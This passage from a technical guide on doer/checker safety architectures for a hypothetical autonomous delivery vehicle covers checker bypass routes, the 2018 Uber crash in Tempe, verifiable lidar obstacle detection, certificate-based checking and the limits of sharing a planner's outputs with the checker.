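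Self-tests detect only some faults, and they run on the computer they are testing. A fault that corrupts the planner's output can also corrupt the test and make it report a pass. Even a correct pass shows only that the planner is working as designed, and nobody has verified that the design is safe. Having the checker supervise the test does not solve this, because the checker would still be checking the planner's health instead of its commands.

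The anti-pattern also appears when designers want a more permissive system. A simple checker's wide margins may force the vehicle to take a long detour around a narrow alley. Because the planner has a more detailed picture of the alley, designers may let it send the checker a message that the path is safe. A malfunctioning planner can send the same message when the vehicle is facing a wall.

Design reviewers should look for any input that lets the doer's command through after the checker has rejected it. The input might have a harmless name, such as "path confirmed". The remedy is to remove it. Koopman and colleagues argue that designers can either accept the detours or build a more discriminating checker and develop all of it with high integrity.

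The planner can still make requests, provided the checker uses its own evidence to decide whether to grant them. In the alley, the planner could request a smaller margin. The checker would allow it only while its own wheel sensor measured a speed below 0.5 m/s, because scraping a wall at that speed would do little harm.

### Commands that miss the switch

Suppose the delivery vehicle's planner, checker, brakes and motor controller all share a CAN bus, a common type of vehicle network on which every device receives every message. The planner should send its commands to the checker, and only the switch should send commands to the motor controller. But an ordinary CAN message carries no proof of which device sent it. If a software fault makes the planner's computer send a message with the switch's identifier, the motor controller will act on it.

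Reviewers can find such paths by tracing backwards from each actuator and listing everything that can send it a command. Anything on the list besides the switch is a potential bypass. Diagnostic ports, remote-control receivers and parking functions deserve particular attention. Tracing forwards from the planner is less reliable, because reviewers tend to follow only the paths the designers intended.

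The remedy is to place the switch next to the actuators and make it the only device connected to them. A check further upstream cannot catch errors introduced after it. In the patent by Koopman and colleagues, one gate tests the planned path, and another tests the trajectory commands that a separate program derives from it. The second gate is needed because an error in that program could turn a safe path into an unsafe command.

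A checker beside the motor receives a steering angle and an acceleration but not the route they belong to, so it may reject commands that would make sense as part of a longer manoeuvre. Designers can also keep an earlier check to catch bad plans before the vehicle has to brake for them, but the safety argument should rely on the check beside the motor.

### When the checker is silent

The switch needs a default action for when no verdict arrives. In some designs, the checker sends a stop signal if it detects danger, and otherwise the doer's command goes through. A crashed checker or a cut wire then has the same effect as approval. In a safer design, the switch sends the fallback's command unless it has just received an approval. A reviewer can tell the two designs apart by asking what the vehicle would do if someone unplugged the checker.

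*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* achieves this through the order in which programs run. In each cycle, the safety controller runs first and puts its command in the actuator's buffer. The complex controller runs next. The decision module runs last and replaces the stored command only if the complex controller's command is safe. If either of the last two crashes or runs late, the buffer still holds the safe command.

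Approvals must also expire. In the patent by Koopman and colleagues, messages arrive on a fixed schedule, and components reject any value older than some multiple of the interval. A limit of a few intervals lets the system tolerate a lost message, but the vehicle keeps driving on the old approval until it expires. If the delivery vehicle's switch accepted approvals up to 0.3 s old instead of 0.1 s, the worst-case stopping distance on a dry road would rise from 18.7 m to 22.0 m.

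The patent also limits the fallback planner, which has a fixed time to stop the vehicle after taking control. When that time runs out, the planner's gate blocks its output and the selector triggers the motion stop.

Stopping safely without the doer usually takes extra hardware. Bhakta (2025), in *Fail-Safe Logic Design Strategies Within Modern FPGA Architectures*, writes that detecting a failure and returning a complex system to a safe state nearly always requires redundant components. For example, the delivery vehicle might have brakes that springs apply when electrical power fails.

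### Shared processors, clocks and power

Running the checker on the doer's computer is cheap, but it gives the doer many ways to interfere with the checker. Course slides from NC State University's *Dependable Systems* (2025) list faults that one piece of code can cause on a shared processor, along with possible ways to detect them.

| What the faulty code does | How the system could detect it |
|---|---|
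| Gets stuck in an endless loop in a high-priority routine | Watchdog timer |
| Keeps important tasks from running | Watchdog timer |
| Fills the message queues or uses up their memory | Test the status that each operating-system call returns |
| Overflows its stack, a region of temporary memory | Stack overflow detection |
| Changes the clock or the settings of the output pins | Check the configuration periodically |
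| Overwrites the duty cycle, which sets the power sent to the output | Only question marks |

A watchdog is a hardware timer that restarts the computer unless the software resets it in time. It can catch a stuck processor, but not one that keeps running and sends the wrong amount of power to a motor, which is the most direct bypass in the table.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* relies on a watchdog timer for protection. A monitoring task wakes up when a safety-critical task should have finished, and resets the timer only if it did. The timer runs out if the safety-critical task has not finished or if an operating-system fault stops the monitoring task. The computer then restarts and loads fresh software from read-only memory.

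Even an instantaneous restart takes processor time away from other work, because interrupted tasks have to begin again. The paper gives an example with three tasks. The first needs 1 unit of processor time in every 3, the second needs 2 in every 8, and the third needs 4 in every 22. Together they use about 77% of the processor, and without a restart they all meet their deadlines. A restart just before time 10 interrupts all three. The third task has completed 3 of its 4 units by then, but it has to start over and misses its deadline at time 22. Designers therefore have to include restarts when they calculate whether the fallback will always finish on time.

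The method also assumes that faults elsewhere can stop output from the safety controller and decision module but can't alter it. A planner that could write to the checker's memory would violate this assumption. It might change the braking rate in the stopping-distance formula, and the checker would keep approving commands on schedule. The design therefore needs separate protection for that memory against a malicious doer.

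Separate hardware removes most of these routes. In *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety* (2009), Bak, Chivukula and colleagues extended Simplex to cover faults in the operating system, the middleware (the software that connects programs) and the microprocessor. Their process automatically builds and checks a description of the architecture, then generates the code for the hardware part. They applied it to a pacemaker and an inverted pendulum. The pendulum's system withstood faults they deliberately introduced into the controller software and the operating system.

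A fallback on another unit can still take over quickly. The prototype in *An Approach to Cost-Efficient Fault Tolerance* detects that one unit has failed, activates a fallback on another and restores the controller's internal state, all within 5 ms. The delivery vehicle would travel 5 cm in that time. However, the test used a controller with only 256 bits of state, and a failed unit is easier to detect than one sending plausible but unsafe commands.

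A cheaper compromise is to partition one computer. Díaz-Alonso of the University of Granada helped develop a system with two processor cores, in which safety-critical and other software run on separate operating systems and communicate through a single protected channel. This can stop one side from using up the other's memory or processor time. But if both cores share a power supply or clock, a fault in that shared part can still affect both.

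Clock faults are easy to overlook because they slow everything on the processor equally. If a fault halved the clock speed, the checker's 0.1 s cycle would last 0.2 s, and a watchdog using the same clock would not detect the fault. The delivery vehicle could then need 20.4 m to stop, 1.7 m more than the checker's calculation allows. The checker or its watchdog needs a clock that the doer can't change.

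*Reactive Approach Generalization*, a technical document from the chip maker Microchip, describes a design in which the safety side supplies and monitors the main controller's power through an isolating transformer and can reset the main controller. Many designers would instead power the small safety controller from the main controller's supply, but a short circuit in the main controller could then shut down both.

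Engineers reviewing a design can list every resource the checker uses and ask whether the doer could exhaust, alter or disable it.

### Data, settings and updates

The doer can also defeat a checker by sending it bad data. On the A340, a fuel computer could suppress the independent low-fuel warning just by having working data links. Any message from the doer that can weaken or disable a check is a potential bypass, even if the doer can't command the actuators directly.

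ASTM F3269 handles incoming data with an input manager, an assured component described by Nagarajan and colleagues. The input manager receives both assured and unassured data, checks that they are valid and consistent, and passes assured data to the checker, the fallback and the switch. When Nagarajan and colleagues wrote, the standard's working group was still debating whether the doer's commands should also go through the input manager. The draft standard sent them straight to the checker and the switch. The input manager would not change the commands, but it could check their format before passing them on.

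Malformed data can pass a test that looks correct. Computers represent the result of an invalid calculation, such as zero divided by zero, as "not a number", and any test of whether that value is greater or less than something comes out false. A checker that rejects accelerations greater than 2 m/s² would therefore let it through, while one that accepts only accelerations of at most 2 m/s² would reject it.

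A well-formed message can still be false, so the checker may use the doer's data only if it can test the content. In the patent by Koopman and colleagues, for example, the untrusted fallback planner proposes limits on acceleration, braking and changes of curvature for the main planner to obey. The fallback's gate tests whether those limits are appropriate before the main planner's gate applies them.

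The checker's settings need the same protection. If the planner's software could change the checker's assumed braking rate from 4 m/s² to 8 m/s², the checker would intervene 11.5 m from an obstacle instead of 18.7 m, and in the worst case the vehicle would hit it at 7.6 m/s. A reviewer can spot this risk by looking for a settings file that the doer can write to, or a single update package that contains both the planner and the checker's settings.

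One remedy is to authenticate the settings. An engineer approves the file and signs it with a cryptographic key that the doer's computer does not hold. At start-up, the checker verifies the signature and version number, and keeps the vehicle stationary if either is wrong. Checking the version number prevents anyone from reinstalling an old file. The signature identifies who approved the values but does not guarantee that they are right. If a setting, such as the vehicle's load, has to change during operation, the checker can choose from a short list of approved values and use the most cautious one when in doubt.

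Updating the doer and checker separately also preserves one of the architecture's main benefits. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the revised F3269 aims to let manufacturers upgrade the doer after certification with as little recertification as possible, which is reasonable only if an upgrade can't alter the checker. *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi, argues for building security into several levels of a drone's hardware and software. It calls this a zero-trust architecture, a computer security term for a system that doesn't trust a message just because it comes from inside the system.

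### The crash in Tempe

Designers may disable even a well-isolated checker for calibration, maintenance or testing, or because it interferes with another component. A reviewer can look for such cases by listing every operating mode and noting which safeguards are active in each.

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 that ATG had fitted with its own automated driving system. Volvo had equipped the car with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both of which could detect pedestrians. These systems were designed to assist human drivers, so they were not checkers in the full sense, but the emergency braking could operate independently of ATG's software.

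The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash and reports in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that all of Volvo's driver assistance systems were active when a person was driving, but switched off automatically when ATG's system took over. The airbags and seat-belt tensioners stayed on.

Volvo and ATG gave two reasons. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each system was likely to misinterpret the other's signals. The brake module also had no way to decide which command took priority if Volvo's emergency braking and ATG's system both sent one, so the car lacked the switch of a doer/checker architecture.

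ATG's radar first detected the woman 5.6 s before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it did not correctly predict her path across the road. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 s before impact.

The system then suppressed braking for one second. ATG had added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms, and wanted to give the software time to verify the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the system did not alert the operator when the delay began. It sounded an alert only 0.2 s before impact, when it also began a plan to slow down gradually. It was designed not to brake hard if hard braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

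The suppression was a bypass inside ATG's own software, because it blocked the emergency response at the moment the software detected an emergency. Removing only the suppression would have achieved little, because ATG also limited the rate at which braking could increase to 5 m/s³. At that rate, reaching the permitted maximum of 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 s.

Volvo simulated how its own systems would have responded, with 20 variations in the woman's movements. The warning would have sounded 2.5 s before impact, and the brakes would have engaged 1.4 s before impact. The car avoided her in 17 of them because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

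These simulations assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at constant speed, so they probably overstate the system's performance. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy. A standard XC90 of the same year either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

The investigators found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone. Contributing factors included ATG's inadequate risk assessment and its ineffective oversight of operators. They also concluded that by disabling Volvo's systems, ATG had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, which increased the risk of testing on public roads, though they did not say this caused the crash. ATG's collision avoidance was in some respects less capable than Volvo's.

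ATG solved both technical problems after the crash. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide when each system's emergency braking would take priority. When testing resumed in December 2018, Volvo's warning and emergency braking stayed on in autonomous mode. ATG also removed the one-second suppression and reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

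### People who can turn it off

With Volvo's systems off, ATG relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency. Several months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The operator on the night of the crash had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console. The investigators called such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. A human checker has little to do when the doer usually performs well, which makes a person a poor replacement for an automatic checker.

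People disable checkers for various reasons, including frequent false trips. Removing every manual override can also be unsafe. Chen and Shin note that cars usually settle conflicts between driver and automation by a fixed order of priority, such as letting emergency braking override the driver, and warn that this can lead to catastrophic accidents. For instance, if the delivery vehicle stopped on a railway crossing because a dirty sensor reported an obstacle, someone would need to be able to move it.

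The override should therefore be narrow. On the delivery vehicle, it could require a physical key, have the motor controller limit the speed to 1 m/s, and end automatically after a minute. It should also disconnect the planner, so that only a person can drive the vehicle during the override. In a review, the warning signs are an off switch in ordinary software settings, an override with no time limit, and a checker that does not turn back on after maintenance.

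### An audit of the delivery vehicle

The audit for an early design of the delivery vehicle might fit on one page. Each test imitates something a malicious planner or a careless person could do.

| Route | What the reviewer finds | Change | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command path | The planner and motor controller share a CAN bus | Connect the actuators only to the switch | Send motor commands from the planner's computer |
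| Override | A "path confirmed" message cancels a rejection | Remove the message | Send it while driving towards a foam barrier |
| Silence | The planner keeps control if no verdict arrives | Brake unless the switch has a fresh approval | Unplug the checker |
| Doer data | The checker gets the vehicle's speed from the planner | Connect a wheel sensor directly to the checker | Make the planner report 0 m/s while moving |
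| Processor and memory | The checker runs on the planner's computer | Move the checker, fallback and switch to their own computer | Overload and crash the planner's computer |
| Power and clock | One supply and one clock serve both computers | Give the safety computer its own | Cut the planner's power and slow its clock |
| Settings and updates | Planner updates can replace the checker's settings | Require a signature made with a separate key | Install an altered file, then an outdated one |
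| Modes | The checker is off in depot mode, which the planner can select | Require a physical key and limit the speed to 1 m/s | Request depot mode on a test road |
| People | Remote operators can turn the checker off | Send their commands through the checker too | Steer towards the barrier by remote control |

The vehicle should stay still, brake or ignore the command in every test. The reviewer then asks the malicious-doer question again. The planner can still block an ambulance, so that gap stays open in the coverage table. The planner and the checker also share a distance sensor. Even if every change in the table works as intended, the checker will approve the planner's command when the sensor reports a clear road but there is an obstacle ahead.

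## Giving the checker data it can trust

The delivery vehicle's checker needs the distance to the nearest obstacle to compare with the stopping distance it calculates. Most driverless vehicles detect obstacles using unverified neural networks. A checker that relied on the planner's network would let the vehicle drive into any parked van that the network missed.

Missed obstacles have contributed to fatal crashes. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) lists four such crashes of partly or fully automated cars for which investigators had published reports. In three, the car did not detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a crash cushion in its path. The fourth was the crash in Tempe, where the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian.

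The original Simplex architecture doesn't solve this. Jackson and colleagues point out that it provides a second controller but not a second perception system, so the software that interprets the sensors remains part of the trusted base. That software is hard to verify, partly because it has no specification. Engineers use machine learning for perception because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are pedestrians.

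One remedy is to give the checker its own, simpler perception. Jackson and colleagues argue that such a checker is unlikely to be verifiable, tolerant (intervening only when necessary) and sensitive (keeping the vehicle safe in a wide range of ordinary conditions) all at once. In their example, snowflakes reflect the laser pulses that a lidar times to measure distances. A checker that brakes for a few nearby reflections will stop in every snowfall, but one that brakes only when at least 10% of the pulses come back from nearby will miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than that. Software that can tell snow from motorcycles would fix both problems, but it would be much harder to verify.

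This argument rests on examples and isn't a proof, but the conflict it describes is real. Designers can give the checker its own simple sensing and accept that it will be less tolerant, require the doer to supply evidence, or let the checker use a few of the doer's outputs.

### A detector that engineers can analyse

Bansal and colleagues start by reducing what the checker has to perceive. A path is free of collisions if it stays outside the area that obstacles occupy, so the checker doesn't need to classify them as cars or rubbish bins. For each obstacle, it needs a distance and a line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. Underestimating the distance only makes the vehicle brake early, but overestimating it can cause a collision, so the designers need a firm limit on overestimates.

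The team finds obstacles with Depth Clustering, an existing geometric method. The lidar spins a vertical stack of lasers, each tilted at a different angle. In each direction, the program starts with the lowest beam and calculates the slope from each reflection to the next one up. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on a vertical surface. If it changes by more than a threshold, such as 10°, the program marks an obstacle.

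Suppose the delivery vehicle's lidar is 1 m above the road. One beam hits the road 10 m ahead, and the next beam up would hit it at 13.1 m. If a box stands 10.5 m ahead, the second beam hits the box 20 cm above the road. The slope between the two reflections is 22°, so the program marks an obstacle. If the box is 12.8 m ahead, the second beam hits it only 2.5 cm up. The slope is then 0.5°, which looks like road.

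A taller box would also block the third beam, and the slope between the two reflections from the box would be 90°. Either the first slope or the jump from it to 90° must be at least 45°, so an obstacle that blocks two beams can't be mistaken for road.

The beams spread out with distance, so a distant obstacle has to be taller to guarantee detection. Bansal and colleagues draw a straight line above the exact limits to get a simple rule. The method always detects an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

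$$y \ge kx + b$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the program's settings. For the lidar on the cars of Waymo, a driverless taxi company, the exact minimum height stayed below 0.5 m out to the sensor's 75 m range. The team also derived versions of the result for leaning obstacles, obstacles raised off the ground, sloping roads and noisy measurements.

The guarantee has three conditions:

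- Every beam that hits something must return a measurable reflection. Fog, dust and very absorbent or transparent surfaces can prevent this.
- The obstacle must be wide enough to catch a beam, which for Waymo's lidar means about 17 cm at 75 m.
- At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. Waymo's main lidar first reaches the road 6.7 m away, so other sensors have to cover the area closer to the car.

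The team tested the method on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo cars. Of the 98,224 labelled objects, 7,565 were far enough away to meet the third condition and posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. The team inspected each one and attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the object or out of place. In the other 10, the program had detected a vehicle but split it into two, so no real misses remained. This is good evidence that the geometry works on real data, but it is weaker than 7,565 independent successes because the same object counts again in successive frames. All 10 split detections, for example, were of the same vehicle.

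### From detection distance to a speed limit

A guaranteed detection distance implies a maximum safe speed. In *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the same team solves the stopping-distance equation for speed:

$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD} - aL$$

Here $a$ is the braking rate, $L$ is the delay before braking, and $D$ is the guaranteed detection distance minus a safety margin. The calculation first requires a height for the smallest obstacle that the vehicle must detect. The team used 0.75 m, to represent the back of a saloon car, with braking at 7.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.01 s. The resulting speed is 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h. These figures imply that $D$ was only about 21 m, although the simulated lidar had a range of 100 m.

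The delay in this example is optimistic. The team measured a worst-case computing time of about 0.048 s for the safety software, which would lower the limit to 17.4 m/s. With the delivery vehicle's total delay of 0.4 s, the limit would be 15.0 m/s.

Weather can matter much more. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth of its normal value and dense fog to a hundredth. If a 100 m lidar could reach only 10 m, the delivery vehicle would have to stay below 7.5 m/s, even if it never accelerated during the delay. With a range of 1 m, the limit would be 1.7 m/s. The vehicle also needs a reliable way to detect a drop in range, but Bansal and colleagues leave that to other methods.

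Perception Simplex runs the geometric detector alongside an ordinary driving system and compares their lists of obstacles. If the driving system has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the checker brakes. In 2,400 simulated runs, the car started at 5 to 40 m/s, with a stationary vehicle 10 to 100 m ahead. In a third of the runs, the team deleted that vehicle from the driving system's perception. Below 17.71 m/s, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked immediately, which is the best any checker could do. Above that speed, the car collided more often than one that braked immediately.

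The design checks perception but not planning. If a deer jumps into the road and the driving system misses it, the checker brakes. Once the driving system detects the deer, the checker releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it. Bansal and colleagues reason that hitting the deer may avoid a worse collision with other vehicles, and that the checker can't judge this. The delivery vehicle would therefore still need its stopping-distance check. It could run that check on the geometric detector's obstacles whether or not the planner had seen them, though it would then stop more often.

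The guarantee also covers only the step that separates obstacles from road. Depth Clustering then filters out noise and groups the remaining points into objects, and nobody has proved that these steps never delete a real obstacle. Such steps are hard to avoid outside a simulator. In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) tested a similar checker on a full-size electric delivery vehicle with eight lidars. It stopped the vehicle if lidar points appeared inside a zone that grew with speed and bent with the steering angle. The team had to add a height cut-off and a clustering program because of false points in the lidar data, but the cut-off did not always separate out the ground.

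After tuning, the vehicle stopped at least 1 m before a stationary obstacle at speeds of about 5 to 20 km/h, and it drove several laps without needless stops. Because the team adjusted the settings until the vehicle met the 1 m target, the result shows that the design can work but doesn't measure how often it would fail. The checker also became more complex as the team made it more tolerant, which supports Jackson and colleagues' argument.

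### Evidence supplied by the doer

In Certified Control, Jackson and colleagues' architecture, the doer does the difficult perception but must give the checker evidence for its conclusion. With each proposed action, it submits a certificate containing selected sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. The sensors sign their readings cryptographically, so the doer can choose which ones to include but can't alter or invent any. As in the sorting example, checking the answer takes much less work than finding it.

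Each lidar reflection is direct evidence that nothing blocks the straight line between the sensor and the point of reflection.

1. The lidar signs its readings and sends them to the planner.
2. The planner discards points with unusually few neighbours, which are probably snowflakes.
3. It arranges the remaining points in rows that cover the cross-section of the lane ahead, and submits them with its command.
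4. The checker tests the distance, spread and density of the points. Every point must be at least the stopping distance away, here 18.7 m. The rows must reach all four edges of the cross-section. No gap between neighbouring points or rows may exceed a fixed limit.
5. If all three tests pass, the switch sends the planner's command. Otherwise, the vehicle brakes.

Suppose neighbouring points in a row are at most 10 cm apart, the rows are at most 20 cm apart, and each point is within 5 cm of its row's height. Any obstacle wider than 10 cm and taller than 30 cm would then block at least one beam in the certificate. That beam's reflection would come from less than 18.7 m away, so the distance test would fail. If the planner mistook a fallen branch for snow and left out its reflections, the resulting gap in the points would fail the density test.

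(Jackson and colleagues count the 5 cm deviation only once, which would give 25 cm. But points in neighbouring rows can deviate in opposite directions, so it has to count twice. Their computer-checked proof covers a single line of fewer than 100 points, and they argued the step to two dimensions by hand.)

The beams also fan out from a single sensor, so they don't cover the whole lane close to the vehicle. If the cross-section is 2 m wide at 18.7 m, the certificate covers a strip only about 0.5 m wide at 5 m. It would not reveal a person who had just stepped out near the vehicle's front corner. A practical certificate would need extra readings of the area close to the vehicle.

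The team tested the idea on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as fallen branches. The checker accepted certificates in falling confetti when the path was clear. It rejected the certificate when the team changed the controller to wrongly filter out the cables. The team proved by hand that the checker's 32 lines of code met the specification. The controller had 2,162 lines, though 2,064 of those were in general-purpose libraries. The team hadn't implemented signing for the lidar data but had measured how long it would take. Signing and verifying 100 points took 1.4 ms with a shared secret and 506 ms with RSA, a common public-key method.

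Certificates can also cover lane markings. The controller submits a camera image and two curves representing the lane's edges. The checker tests whether the curves are parallel, the right distance apart and aligned with markings in the image. The checker caught several wrong detections on recorded drives with openpilot, an open-source driving system. Each check took 0.18 s on a laptop, which is too slow for the delivery vehicle's 0.1 s cycle.

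The team also wrote four malicious controllers. One proposed false lane lines, one altered the image or its timestamp, one sent old images and one sent nothing. The checker detected all four, but it accepted images up to 0.8 s old, a delay that would add 8 m to the delivery vehicle's stopping distance.

Cameras can mistake a bright line on a wall for a lane marking. The team imitated this by raising one strip of tape on a platform, and a version that combined camera and lidar data correctly rejected the tape. But the controller calculated where the ground was without providing evidence for it, so that calculation was still part of the trusted base.

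Certificates have other limits. The lidar certificate can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss a tall, thin pole. The lane check failed when queuing cars hid the markings or the paint had faded. A planner that can't assemble a good certificate will stop the vehicle even when the road is clear. On an open road, the upper beams may hit nothing within range, so an outdoor version would need a rule for beams that never return. The method also assumes that the doer can supply evidence for its decisions, which may not be true of a single network that turns sensor data directly into steering commands.

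### Borrowing one of the doer's outputs

Perception Simplex can't determine which lane an obstacle is in, so it may brake for a car parked safely in the next lane. A lane detector would help, but lane detectors are usually neural networks, and safety standards generally bar the checker from using unverified outputs. *Synergistic Simplex*, which the same research group published in May 2026, sets out when an exception is acceptable.

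The designer draws a graph of the driving software, with an arrow wherever one function depends on another's output. The checker guards one function, here obstacle detection, and every other function falls into one of three groups.

| Relation to obstacle detection | Example | May the checker use its output? |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream, because obstacle detection depends on it | Image preprocessing | No |
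| Independent, because neither depends on the other | Lane detection | Yes |
| Downstream, because it depends on obstacle detection | Path planning | No, because this would create a loop that the proof doesn't cover |

Upstream outputs are dangerous to share because one fault can make both the doer and the checker fail. If preprocessing erases a van from the image, the doer misses the van, and a checker using the same image may miss it too. An error in lane detection, however, doesn't cause the doer to miss an obstacle. The proof shows that if the lanes are correct, a missed obstacle still can't cause a collision, the same guarantee Perception Simplex gives.

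The checker then brakes for obstacles in the car's lane, releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes and ignores the rest. The team tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a learned driver called TransFuser++. To imitate missed obstacles, they recorded the driver's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. They ran each configuration 10 times.

| | Obstacle in the same lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
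|---|---|---|---|
| Learned driver alone | 100% | 100% | 10.5 s |
| With Perception Simplex | 0% | 10% | 15.3 s |
| With lane data added | 0% | 70% | 15.1 s |

Neither checked version completed a route with the obstacle in the car's lane, because each run ended when the car stopped. With the obstacle in the next lane, there were no collisions. The lane data raised the number of completed routes from one to seven, a large difference for so few runs. But the comparison used only one simple scenario with no other traffic.

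The checker can also send information to the doer. When it rejects a command, it can send the planner the obstacle it found and ask for a new plan. This is safe because the checker also tests the new command and uses the fallback if it fails. TransFuser++ can't accept obstacles as constraints, so the team tested the feedback separately with a planner in another simulator, nuPlan. The car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when the planner had started to change lanes before the car reached the braking zone. The team has not yet tested communication in both directions in a single system.

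### How far the assumptions hold

The guarantee applies to stationary obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex* notes that it also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, and argues that this makes it useful on motorways with separated carriageways. But a car changing lanes is not moving away, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and this gap matters more when the checker uses lane data. When a cyclist is in the next lane, the checker only releases the throttle, and if the cyclist then swerves into the car's path, there may be too little room to stop.

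The paper also assumes that lane detection is correct, and compares this to assuming that the brakes work. It argues that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger because it may drift into oncoming traffic. That is true, but the new design's checker is less able to limit the damage. Suppose the network misses a parked van and misplaces the lane boundary, so that the van appears to be in the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake, while the new design would only release the throttle.

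The paper's formulas show the drawback. Suppose the lane detector and the obstacle detector are both wrong. Let $f_1$ be the probability that the lane error alone leads to an unsafe action, $f_2$ the probability that the missed obstacle leads to one if nothing intervenes, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane error also makes the checker fail.

| Design | Probability of an unsafe action | With $f_1$ = 0.1, $f_2$ = 0.9, $f_3$ = 0.5 |
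|---|---|---|
| No checker | $f_1 + f_2 - f_1 f_2$ | 0.91 |
| Perception Simplex | $f_1$ | 0.10 |
| With lane data added | $f_1 + f_2 f_3 - f_1 f_2 f_3$ | 0.51 |

With these illustrative values, the added risk is five times the older design's risk. It is marginal, as *Synergistic Simplex* calls it, only if $f_3$ is small or the two detectors rarely fail together.

Whether they rarely fail together depends on what "independent" means. In the paper, two functions are independent if neither feeds the other, but they can still fail from the same cause. TransFuser++ is a single model that produces both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. The paper treats these outputs as independent, but low sun in the camera or a fault in any network layers they share could corrupt both. The proof remains valid because it applies only when the lanes are correct, but such shared failures mean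 it covers fewer of the situations in which the checker is needed.

Shared causes make joint errors far more common, as they do with separately written programs. If each output is wrong in one situation in 1,000 and half of those errors come from a shared cause, both are wrong in about one situation in 2,000. That is 500 times as often as if the errors were unrelated, so the risk estimate needs a separate term for shared failures. The experiments can't show how common these failures are, because replaying old commands simulates a missed obstacle without disturbing the lane detector.

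The delivery vehicle would be safer if it took lane boundaries from a surveyed map and a separately assured position. If the designers want to use the planner's lane detector instead, they could require a lane certificate with each output. Without either safeguard, the 70% completion rate does not justify letting a shared network determine when the checker brakes.

### When the planner and checker share a sensor

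None of these designs removes the sensors from the trusted base. *Synergistic Simplex* assumes that they all work, and a signature in Certified Control doesn't correct a wrong reading. If a knock tilts the delivery vehicle's lidar up by 1°, its beams will be 33 cm too high at 18.7 m and could pass over a low obstacle, but the lidar would still sign the readings.

The designs do respond differently to some faults. Suppose the planner has missed a van parked in the lane, within the stopping distance.

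| What else goes wrong | Independent lidar detector | Lidar certificate | Detector with the doer's lane data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
| The van's surface returns no reflections | May drive on | Brakes | May drive on |
| The planner's lane data put the van in the next lane | Brakes | May drive on, unless a lane check catches the error | Releases the throttle |
| The lidar reports the van as much farther away | May drive on | May drive on | May drive on |

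When reflections are missing, the certificate is safer because it treats a gap in the data as a lack of evidence, while the detectors treat it as empty space. The delivery vehicle's detector could adopt part of this rule by requiring reflections from the road surface all the way to the stopping distance and slowing the vehicle if they disappeared. This would also detect fog and a dirty lidar window, but wet roads can reflect laser light away from the sensor and might cause needless stops.

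All three designs fail if a lidar reports plausible but wrong distances. The remedy is a second sensor that works on a different principle, such as a radar connected only to the safety computer. The input manager can then compare the two sensors' readings. A second lidar of the same model would help if the first one broke, but fog would affect both. The radar needs its own mounting, power supply and calibration file, or one fault could still disable both sensors.

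The designers also have to decide what the vehicle does when the two sensors disagree. The cautious rule is to brake if either one reports an obstacle, so that an obstacle goes unnoticed only if both miss it. But the vehicle then also brakes for false reports from either sensor. If each sensor reports an obstacle that isn't there once every 50 hours of driving, and these errors are unrelated, the delivery vehicle will brake unnecessarily about once every 25 hours.

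## Limiting false trips without weakening the check

Every false trip makes the delivery vehicle brake unnecessarily, which can cause an accident. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², and a driver 10 m behind at the same speed reacts after 1.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s². The driver hits the back of the vehicle at about 3 m/s. Narrower margins would reduce the number of false trips, but the checker would miss real hazards. It is better to choose a remedy that suits the cause, which may be bad sensor data, a badly chosen property or the simplicity of the checker itself.

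### Why a simple checker rejects safe actions

The checker's envelope has to lie inside the recoverable set. A simple test can describe only a simple boundary, so simpler tests usually reject a larger share of the safe states.

For example, the designers could choose any of four rules for the gap ahead. All four are safe on a dry road at speeds up to 12 m/s, with the vehicle's usual delays and brakes.

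| Rule | Gap required at 6 m/s | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed 25.5 m | 25.5 m | Distance |
| 0.3 m plus 2.1 m for each m/s of speed | 12.9 m | Distance and speed |
| Stopping distance, if the planner might accelerate | 8.3 m | The same, with a longer calculation |
| Stopping distance, if the planner's command is to hold speed | 6.9 m | The command too, and proof that the motor obeys it |

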